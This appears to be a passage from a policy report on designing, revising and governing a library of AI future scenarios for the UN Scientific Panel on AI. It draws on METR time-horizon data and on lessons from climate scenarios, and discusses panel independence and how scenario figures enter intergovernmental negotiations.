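|---|---|---|
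| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None; it replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI | All new |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Security from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

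Some of these changes respond to events and others correct mistakes. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" partly because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. The adoption score in "Transformation Economy" rose because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it, which was just as true in 2023. A department that tested a retraining scheme against "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has more reason to redo the work than one that used "AI Disappoints", because its scenario was never quite consistent, while "AI Disappoints" only became dated later.

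Old and new scores are also hard to compare, because the Government Office for Science defines its scale relative to the AI of the day. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 means that progress slows in the new version instead of continuing. The slowdown starts from a much higher level, so the lower score doesn't mean that AI is weaker.

Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the annex but 3 in the scenario itself, so an analyst looking for every future with restricted access, say a score of 2 or less, would include it if they used the annex and leave it out if they used the scenario. On the web page, the description of the chart for people who can't see it puts Slow Burn's security at around 5, although the score is 4. The Government Office for Science's PDF also gives three different dates for the first set: April 2024 on the contents page, April 2025 in the annex heading and January 2024 in the table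 below it.

A machine-readable record would prevent most of these slips. Editors would store each score once, with the version of the scale, the date and the reason for any change, and a program would generate the charts, annexes and narrative headings from that record. Each scenario would also need a permanent identifier, so that a ministry's files on AI Disappoints still lead to the scenario after it is renamed Slow Burn. The editors would still have to decide whether Slow Burn's access score should be 2 or 3.

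### Has AI already passed the floor?

A capability score of 1 represents the slowest progress the Government Office for Science considers plausible. At this score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself or learn continuously after release.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying large matrices in fewer steps than any earlier one. On 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). That day it also released AI solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. These are breakthroughs by any ordinary standard, so AI has passed this part of the floor in mathematics and theoretical computer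 science. The Government Office for Science names mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory.

AI has also reached the floor's task length, "days" of an experienced person's work, at least on tests. METR's latest time horizon is 27 hours, or more than three working days. A slow scenario that ends in 2030 at that length would now require progress to nearly stop for almost four years.

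Other parts of the floor remain. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The new proofs are not evidence that models keep learning after release, or that they can make breakthroughs in biology or materials science, which require experiments.

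The editors should therefore rewrite the floor but keep the two scenarios that use it. Slow Burn can still describe a slowdown after 2028, as long as AI can already prove major theorems when the slowdown begins. The new text should also define "autonomously", because reviewers could disagree about whether a proof counts if AI did all the work of proving it but people chose the problem and paid for the computing power.

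### How far away is a month of work?

In the middle trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a working month after

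$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{27}\right) \approx 2.63\,d \text{ months.}$$

That is about 9.5 months at the recent pace, or early September 2027. At the seven-month pace that the Government Office for Science cites, it is about 18 months, or the middle of 2028. The seven-month figure is rounded. METR (2026) gives the trend for 2019 to 2025 as 196 days, or about six and a half months, which would make the date about a month earlier.

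These dates depend on how accurately METR measured the 27-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of success rate matters even more. The last row of the table shows the horizon at 80% success instead of 50%, assuming that the 80% horizon is still about one-eighth as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

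| Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to a working month | Months at the recent pace | Months at the seven-month pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, as reported | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18 |
| 62 hours (METR's figure is too low) | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 hours (METR's figure is too high) | 3.8 | 14 | 27 |
| 3.4 hours (80% success) | 5.6 | 20 | 39 |

Even the slowest of these cases reaches a working month in early 2030. On this indicator, the trajectory that the Government Office for Science calls a continuation looks late even if progress returns to its earlier, slower pace.

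However, the indicator mostly covers software tasks whose results a computer can check. The Government Office for Science warns that time horizons don't directly measure messier work or adoption, and that its trajectories are not extrapolations from a single benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's extrapolations come from a different index, so dividing METR's 27 hours by 33 would be wrong. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so even the seven-month pace may be too fast for real research work.

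Equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth since early 2024, when the horizon was about 4 minutes, may therefore have been easy progress and a poor guide to growth from 27 hours to 167.

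All this supports changing one assumption in the middle trajectory. Its editors could move the date for the month-long software task forward to 2027 or 2028 and leave the date for other remote work at 2029 or 2030. They should also set an upper limit on task length, because "a month or longer" includes a year, so no measurement above a month could show that the trajectory had become too slow.

### "Business as usual"

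Climate researchers designed RCP8.5, the highest of the four concentration pathways published in 2011, to represent the upper end of emissions in a world without climate policy. Many studies then presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new, and readers took it for the most likely outcome.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the default pathway. It implied roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while renewable energy was getting cheaper and many countries had adopted climate policies. They expected about 3°C of warming under existing policies, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They still wanted researchers to keep the pathway for studying unlikely but dangerous outcomes.

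Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions*. They found that total CO₂ emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's, and argued that it was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Since warming depends mainly on accumulated CO₂, they considered the pathway a good choice for planning over the next few decades. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway.

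Hausfather and Peters make the stronger case about the label. The four pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a close match up to then is weak evidence about 2100. But Schwalm and colleagues had a fair point about purpose. An engineer who needs a severe test for a bridge in 2045 may reasonably use a pathway that nobody expects to hold until the end of the century.

The change came with the next generation of scenarios for the world's climate models, set out in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. The new set still includes a high scenario, but with lower emissions. The paper also finds that many of the old low pathways no longer match emissions in the 2020s,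 because they assumed cuts that did not happen. A review that looked only for exaggerated dangers would have missed these outdated low pathways.

Six years passed between Hausfather and Peters's objection and the replacement. Editors could have corrected the label quickly, because they didn't need new model runs to tell users that RCP8.5 was a severe test and not a default. A library should therefore record what each scenario is for, and review that purpose separately from the scenario's numbers. The British middle trajectory already needs such a review, because anyone who takes "progress continues" to mean the present rate of progress in software would plan for the wrong year.

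### The retracted damage estimate

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that its members use to test whether banks could withstand climate change and climate policy. For its fifth set, in November 2024, the NGFS adopted a new estimate of how warming reduces economic output. The estimate came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature* that April. The study projected that average incomes by mid-century would be 19% lower than without climate change, regardless of emissions until then.

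In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose economic data had serious errors, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% of output to 23%. *Nature* retracted the original study by Kotz and colleagues on 3 December 2025, 13 months after the NGFS scenarios came out. They had corrected the data and their treatment of uncertainty, which changed their mid-century estimate to 17%, with a wider range. They accepted that the changes were too large for an ordinary correction.

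The mid-century figure changed little, so a bank that used it to test ten-year loans may not have been far wrong. A pension fund that looked at 2100 had a bigger problem. Both needed to know which of their numbers came from the study, and they could find out because the NGFS had published an explanatory note on the new estimate with its scenarios. Carbon prices and energy use came from other models, so there was no need to throw out the whole set.

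An AI library should make this easier by listing a source for every number. If METR withdrew a time horizon, a search could find every scenario that used it, including the OECD's and the British government's. Editors also shouldn't wait for a retraction before warning readers. Nearly four months passed between the published criticism and *Nature*'s decision, and adding a warning beside the affected figures in August would have taken little work.

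### Rules for a library

RCP8.5 and the NGFS scenarios went wrong in different ways, and their users needed different advice. A library could use four labels:

| Status | Meaning | What users should do |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Editors have reviewed it and its expiry date has not passed | Use it |
| Expired | The date has passed without a review | Check its main assumptions before starting new work |
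| Superseded | It was sound for its time, but a newer version exists | Finish work in progress, and start new work with the new version |
| Withdrawn | It contains an error that could change results | Stop using the affected parts and check finished work |

Scheduled reviews catch slow changes that no single event would reveal. At METR's recent doubling time, the time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. For capability assumptions, a short review of only the starting values and indicators every six months seems a reasonable minimum. Assumptions about law or employment change more slowly, so an annual review would probably be enough. Every scenario should also have an expiry date soon after its next scheduled review, so that readers can see when an underfunded library has gone out of date.

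Some events call for revising scenarios before the next scheduled update. Pandemic modellers issued new scenarios within weeks when Omicron appeared, and AI forecasters have also updated early. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The *AI 2027* group responded between its regular quarterly updates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

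The evidence behind this revision is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. This kind of trigger should start a review within days, but it shouldn't change a scenario's numbers automatically. METR's central estimate is well below the threefold speed-up that the Centre for Future Generations uses as its threshold for automated AI research, and only the top of METR's range reaches it.

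One surprising measurement can also mislead. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, was close to the original forecast. An editor who had rewritten a pathway in March might have had to change it back.

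A numerical trigger should therefore allow for measurement error. If the measured time horizon is more than twice or less than half of a pathway's value for the same date, the editors could post a notice. If two successive measurements differ from the pathway's values for their dates by a factor of four in the same direction, the editors could open a full review. The pathway and the measurements must be based on the same version of METR's test. Triggers should respond to slow progress as well as fast, since a library revised only in response to fast progress will drift towards its fastest scenario.

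Old versions should stay online with their data and the reason for their replacement, because a scenario that seems wrong may later look more accurate. For example, *AI 2027* seemed a few years too early to its writers at the end of 2025, and an editor could reasonably have marked it superseded. By November 2026, its writers estimated that AI's acceleration of progress was about five months ahead of the story's schedule. If the old version and its data were still available, editors could restore such a scenario under a new version number and compare each forecast with what happened.

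Frequent revision causes problems for users. If Transformation Economy had changed while the British health department was interviewing people about its own version, early and late interviewees would have discussed different futures. Each published version should therefore stay unchanged, and any revision, however small, should get a new version number. Editors could make ordinary revisions only on announced dates and support the previous version for another year, so that a department could finish its study. They should tell users about serious errors at once rather than wait for the next scheduled revision.

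A new set should keep at least one scenario with the same assumptions as before. When climate researchers moved from the RCPs to the SSPs, for example, they kept forcing levels such as 2.6, 4.5 and 8.5. A labour ministry could then run its updated employment model on both the unchanged scenario and the new one, and see how much of the change in its unemployment figure came from the model and how much from the scenario.

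## Who should build the library, and how can it stay independent?

The UN Panel should set the format of a scenario library and assess what goes into it, but research teams outside the Panel should write most of the scenarios. Climate science has divided the work in roughly this way since 2006. That arrangement led to delays, which would do far more harm in AI, so the Panel would have to coordinate the teams more actively than the IPCC did. It would also have to convince people that its judgements are independent, and several researchers think it has not yet done so.

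### Write, commission or catalogue

A scientific body can write scenarios itself, commission them from teams it chooses, or catalogue and assess what researchers produce.

| Model | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The IPCC up to 2000 | One coherent set, on the body's own schedule | The body has to judge its own work |
| Commission | The central banks' NGFS, which gets its climate scenarios from research institutes | The client gets what it needs | The client's choice of teams and questions shapes the results |
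| Catalogue | The IPCC since 2006 | Many models, and assessors who can criticise them freely | Gaps, delays and too many scenarios from a few teams |

Outside modelling teams calculated the IPCC's scenarios of 2000, but the IPCC had to answer for them because it had set the terms and published the result as its own report. From 2002 Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, argued that the scenarios exaggerated future growth in poor countries because the modellers had compared national incomes at market exchange rates instead of by what the money could buy. The modellers replied that a correction would hardly change emissions. Whichever side was right, the IPCC was supposed to assess the research on emissions, and that research now included its own disputed scenarios.

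In April 2006, at a session in Mauritius, the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios. Researchers would develop the next ones, and the IPCC would encourage the work and assess the results. The IPCC still wanted a few benchmark scenarios for climate modellers, and it convened the 2007 meeting in the Netherlands at which researchers planned them.

Using scenarios written by others gave the IPCC more variety and freedom. The 2022 collection drew on far more models than the scenarios of 2000, and the IPCC's vetters could reject about a quarter of the scenarios they checked without disowning the IPCC's own work.

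The IPCC lost control over the scenarios' timing and coverage. The complete social scenarios arrived too late for the fifth assessment, and a single study supplied about half of the 2022 collection. Responsibility also became harder to assign. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) that assessing other people's pathways is not neutral. Their example was bioenergy with carbon capture, a barely tested technology that modellers relied on to reach low levels of warming. Once the IPCC had featured those pathways, governments could treat the technology as a realistic option, although no single body had decided that it was realistic.

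### What the UN Panel has to work with

The Panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposed them after a five-week open call, with no more than two from any country, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Nearly all have other full-time jobs. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before their July report.

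The Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. In its comments on a draft of the founding resolution, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research and would only gather and summarise what others had found. Businesses have an interest in such a limit because a panel that cannot produce evidence depends on those who have it. The final wording keeps "analysing", which leaves room to compare and test scenarios, though writing a whole set from scratch would stretch that wording.

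Judging by the order of its references, the Panel already seems to have drawn on *AI Horizons* for its sketch of possible AI trajectories. For that 2025 study, the AI Alliance Network held 21 foresight sessions and 32 interviews with researchers from 36 countries. A catalogue would let readers compare it with competing studies.

The Panel must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it. A library fits this requirement fairly well, since an entry can describe what happens with and without a licensing law and leave the choice to governments. But whoever picks the policies to compare has some influence over that choice. If every entry about agents tested licensing and none tested company liability, ministers would probably discuss licensing rather than liability.

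Staffing is the tightest constraint. The Panel's July report lists 21 people in the secretariat, including nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, but only three who help with editing and drafting. A library of six pathways and 30 event scenarios, each reviewed every six months, would need 72 reviews a year, or about one every five days. The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private philanthropy, the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors.

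### What the military limit removes

The General Assembly restricted the Panel to non-military matters. The Panel interprets this as excluding autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

The limit would remove military competition, an important cause, from several existing scenarios. One of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios is called Arms Race. The British set includes global cooperation among its six critical uncertainties, though not militarisation, and cooperation depends heavily on whether governments see AI as a weapon. In the British scenario Take-Off, the Panel could describe the commercial side of the race with China but not the military side. A foreign ministry would then miss one of the main reasons cooperation collapsed, and might work on trade agreements when it needed arms control.

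The boundary is hard to draw for cyberattacks. An attack on hospital websites is within the mandate if criminals carry it out and probably outside it if an army does, but officials seldom know who is responsible in the first few days. The Panel could write such an entry from the hospitals' point of view and leave the attacker unidentified. Officials could use that entry to rehearse the emergency response, but not the decision about how to respond to another state.

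Military scenarios therefore need different authors. If a university or research institute hosted the library, it could list military entries in the same format, and the Panel would not assess them. A library that the Panel wrote and owned would have to leave them out.

### The dispute over independence

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in June 2026 that the Panel's authority depends on two conflicting requirements. It must respond to governments' priorities and reflect their circumstances to earn their trust, but it must also leave scientists free to present evidence that governments dislike. The science loses credibility if governments are too involved, but the findings may be irrelevant to policymakers if governments are not involved at all.

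Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. By his account, these countries wanted a modest channel for guiding the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution with no rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, whereas the UN Panel's leaders have to write their own.

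A week after the Panel published its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. The Panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. It had not explained how it settled disagreements or why it gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of its most prominent members. They added that none of this is evidence of capture. In October, Tucker and colleagues raised the same problem again, asking why the Panel had devoted its first brief to the OpenAI incident.

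The Panel's published safeguards address part of the independence question. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest and, as UN experts, promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. At a UN briefing on 1 July, Bengio defended separating science from policy. He said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example.

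These safeguards deal mainly with pressure from governments and the UN. They help much less with financial ties, because readers cannot check disclosures they cannot see. This problem became more pressing on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of this kind can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

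The critics are right about disclosure, and it need not take much space. Their July article ends with notes disclosing that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel and that the magazine had received money from the Omidyar Network. Their complaint about topics is weaker, since any group with four months to write a report must leave things out. Still, the Panel could have explained its choices in a page. A library could do the same by publishing a list of every proposed scenario, with reasons for each rejection.

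Funding is a harder problem. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) asked for fixed annual money from the UN or, failing that, many small contributions. A pooled fund with a cap on each donor's share looks more dependable than fixed UN money, because the Secretary-General complained at the July briefing that member states do not always pay their contributions in full and on time.

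Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would make choices that favour someone. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI, though meant to be neutral, leaves out the people who design and train it. Scenario writers face the same problem when they choose how to describe an event. "Agents entered the hospital's network" and "a company released agents that it had not tested on hospital networks" can describe the same event, but the second is more likely to make readers think of liability.

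### Should governments have a vote?

Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed dividing the work between two bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. A council of 40 elected member states would approve the experts and the final text. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority. Morse, Trager and Lall hoped that governments would take more notice of a report they had approved, and that voting would be faster than reaching the consensus the IPCC requires.

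A two-thirds majority of the 40 states is 27, so a government that disliked a passage would need 26 allies to rewrite it, which is reasonable protection for the text. But the council would also need 27 votes to approve the report as a whole, so 14 states could block it. This is a serious weakness for scenarios, because a government may tolerate a finding that cyberattacks are increasing and still oppose a scenario in which one starts on its territory. Authors who expected a vote would probably make such scenarios vaguer, which would leave emergency planners with less to rehearse.

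The General Assembly did not create a council of states, but a library could still give governments an advisory role, as the *International AI Safety Report* does. Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers, who comment on the report's content and promote its findings at home, while the chair and the writers keep the final say. But the 30 are the countries that the British government invited to its 2023 summit, and most of the UN's 193 members are not among them.

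A library could invite every member state to name an adviser, request scenarios and attach signed comments. The Safety Report could not serve as an outside check on the library, because Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

### Company staff and company data

Other scientific bodies handle members' interests in quite different ways. The descriptions of the rules for the IPCC and the two health bodies come from Tucker and colleagues' summary.

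| Body | Rule on interests |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel for the EU's AI Act | Experts should be independent of every AI provider |
| European Medicines Agency | Members' disclosure forms are in a public, searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests are disclosed before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Members disclose confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the forms |
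| UN Panel | Members must disclose, but the July report contains no declarations |

The first rule, which the European Union (2025) adopted, would exclude several members of the UN Panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, the four that Oweke counts as American big tech. It also lists a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank that develops the GigaChat models, and several founders of smaller AI firms. The EU's experts can trigger action against a provider, which justifies a strict rule. The UN Panel has no such power, and the same rule would deprive it of people who know how companies build and deploy these systems.

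Morse and colleagues wanted to keep industry off the main committee but would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Three people would make up 15% to 20% of those preparing the first drafts, compared with 10% of the UN Panel by Oweke's count. Banning companies from the main committee can therefore leave them with more influence over the text than they would have with a few seats on it.

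For a library, recusing members with conflicts of interest from particular entries seems better than banning them. An employee of a company that sells coding agents could explain what those agents can do, but should not help decide whether a scenario about failing agents is plausible, or grade evidence about a competitor. A standing committee would have to enforce this, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, because members are poor judges of their own conflicts.

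The Panel would still depend on company data even if it excluded every company employee. At the July briefing, Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that everyone else gets what developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warned against developers' self-assessment and then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR, which measures those task lengths, is not a developer, but it needs companies' permission to test unreleased models.

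The library could label each number as a developer's own claim, a measurement that needed a developer's permission, or a measurement that anyone could repeat. If a scenario's most important threshold were supported only by a developer's claim, editors would know to look for another indicator. Ressa suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access to usage data in a form that protects privacy. A labour ministry could then see how firms use agents without relying on a company's summary.

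### Regions, dissent and review

The Panel is much more diverse than the groups that wrote the existing AI scenarios, but nationality is an imperfect guide to perspective. Of its eight members from African countries, four hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. They may know their home countries very well, but a scenario about a Ugandan hospital needs an author who has recently worked in one.

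An open catalogue would not by itself make the library's authorship more representative. The need for a large model kept developing countries out of the main climate scenarios. Event scenarios don't need one, so a panel could start with those and pay teams in under-represented regions to write them. The host should count lead authors by workplace as well as nationality.

Consensus is another obstacle to a good library. Ressa described the July report as "the minimum we all agree on" and said that a group of 40 builds towards the centre. Seeking consensus makes statements of fact more trustworthy, but it would remove the extreme scenarios that planners most need, since a few sceptics could veto either a plateau or a rapid take-off. The library should include a scenario if a competent minority finds it plausible and can say why. Members who disagree should publish signed objections beside it.

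Morse and colleagues propose that the experts include every credible position. They would also let an industry council and a civil society council add footnotes, but only by unanimous vote. The industry council would include both large developers and their smaller rivals, who would seldom all agree on a useful footnote. Letting individual members comment under their own names would be more useful, as would keeping scientists' objections separate from those of governments and companies.

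Short deadlines weaken outside review more than any other safeguard. Reviewers sent the IPCC more than 78,000 comments on the first volume of its sixth assessment, which is one reason its assessments take six or seven years. The UN Panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after its July report. It then released its September brief as an "advance unedited version", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than annual reports. A single scenario is short enough to review more quickly. Five outside reviewers could read one in two weeks, and its authors could publish their replies with the entry.

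### A catalogue that does not wait

The catalogue model best fits the Panel's mandate and small staff. Its main drawback is slowness, but much of the IPCC's delay came from large models and a long chain of teams that needed one another's results. The American pandemic hub also relied on independent teams but finished most rounds in about five weeks, because its organisers fixed the questions, the format and the deadline.

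UNU's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a policy brief from the United Nations University, says that fields like AI need faster reporting and new ways of combining kinds of expertise. An AI library could work like this:

1. A group of universities on several continents hosts the library, with money from the pooled fund.
2. The Panel publishes the common format and a short list of missing scenarios, such as very capable AI with slow adoption.
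3. Research teams submit drafts within five weeks. The host checks units, dates and sources.
4. The host publishes each draft that passes, with the label "not yet assessed".
5. Panel members without a stake in the entry assess it after outside review, and publish their verdict and any dissent.
6. The Panel compares the whole collection in its annual report and says what is still missing.

Publishing before assessment saves time, but some users will ignore the label and treat anything that appears alongside the Panel's name as endorsed. The host should therefore leave unassessed entries out of its default download and put the label in every chart as well as on the web page. It could correct numbers under published rules without waiting for the Panel to meet.

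The Panel should write one kind of entry itself, the event scenario based on a major incident. Its members may have the best overview of the evidence after such an incident, and the September brief appeared only about two months after the events it describes. They could turn a brief like that into a scenario while officials still remember the incident. Someone else would then have to assess the scenario.

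## How do scenarios enter negotiations between governments?

Climate scenarios have entered international agreements mainly as single numbers. Since 2021, governments have repeatedly used figures from the IPCC's scenarios to agree how far global emissions must fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but they have not agreed who should make the cuts. Governments negotiating over AI have no comparable number. Laboratory experiments suggest that a rough one would do little to make them cooperate, so a scenario library would have to help them in other ways.

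### From model runs to treaty text

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) reports that CO₂ emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in model pathways with no or limited overshoot of 1.5°C. In the middle half of those pathways, the fall is between 40% and 60%.

Three years later, the members of the Paris Agreement used this result in the *Glasgow Climate Pact* (2021), adopted under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). They recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C "requires" deep reductions, including a 45% cut in CO₂ by 2030. They left out the range, the word "about" and any mention of models or overshoot, and so presented a description of model runs as something the whole world must do to stay within the limit.

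The IPCC's next assessment replaced 45% with 43%, which covers all greenhouse gases and is measured against 2019 levels. The EU's *Submission on views for the consideration of outputs component of the GST* (2023) urged other governments to accept this figure and a 60% cut by 2035. Both figures appear in the UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), the outcome of the Paris Agreement's regular review of progress. The text specifies "no or limited overshoot", which is looser than it sounds because, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*, such pathways have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.6°C or less throughout the century.

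Governments handled another scenario result in the stocktake more carefully. When they cited the finding that global emissions peak before 2025, they mentioned "global modelled pathways and assumptions" and added that this did not imply a peak in every country by then. They attached no such warning to the 43% figure, probably because a global percentage doesn't single anyone out, while a peak date could be read as an instruction to any country whose emissions are still growing.

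The percentage cut in emissions that climate negotiators take from scenarios does not bind any government. In Glasgow, governments asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets "as necessary" by the end of 2022, taking national circumstances into account. Their pledges at the time implied that emissions in 2030 would be 13.7% above the 2010 level. In 2023 they called on one another to contribute to global efforts such as tripling renewable energy capacity, and left each country to decide how. Their pledges at that point would have put 2030 emissions 2% below the 2019 level, or 5.3% below if countries also met their conditional pledges, some of which depended on receiving finance.

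An older IPCC figure was more specific, implying that developed countries should cut emissions to 25–40% below the 1990 level by 2020. They missed it, and governments recorded this in their decisions of 2023 and 2025. Naming a group made clear who had fallen short, though it did not produce the cuts.

The 43% has gradually lost its place in the texts:

| Conference | Figure for 2030 | Place in the text | Expected warming if countries carry out their pledges |
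|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | CO₂ 45% below 2010 | Numbered paragraph | Not stated beside the figure |
| Dubai, 2023 | All greenhouse gases 43% below 2019 | Numbered paragraph | 2.1–2.8°C |
| Belém, 2025 | The same | Preamble only | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Antalya, 2026 | None in the draft's opening section | Governments did not adopt the draft | About 2.6°C |

The Belém text is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). The negotiators' draft in Antalya, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed deep concern that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on the Antalya pact. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third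 World Network, which is generally critical of rich countries' positions, but by their account the dispute was over fossil fuels, not a percentage.

Arithmetic had also made the figure harder to use. Cutting emissions by 43% evenly over the 11 years from 2019 takes about 5% a year. If emissions at the end of 2026 were still at the 2019 level, it would take

$$1 - 0.57^{1/4} \approx 13\%$$

a year for the remaining four years. A negotiated number with a fixed date needs an expiry date as much as a scenario does.

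### How governments shape the science

The 45% figure came from a summary that governments had already approved. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve each summary line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the assessment itself. Negotiators therefore cannot easily dismiss a sentence that their own government has accepted. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval sessions have become more difficult as climate change has become more political.

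At a session in Berlin in April 2014, governments approving the summary of a scientific report removed figures that sorted the world's emissions by countries' income. The figures, drafted by scientists, showed rapid growth in upper-middle-income countries such as China. The emissions data were not in doubt, but some developing countries feared that negotiators would use the income groups to share out obligations, in place of the climate convention's own division between developed and developing countries. The scientists kept the figures in the full report.

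AI scenarios could have the same problem. Modellers may find it convenient to divide countries into "frontier states" and "other states", but a government that plans to build its own frontier model would see these as treaty categories. A library could reduce the problem by storing country-level results where they exist and letting readers group the countries themselves.

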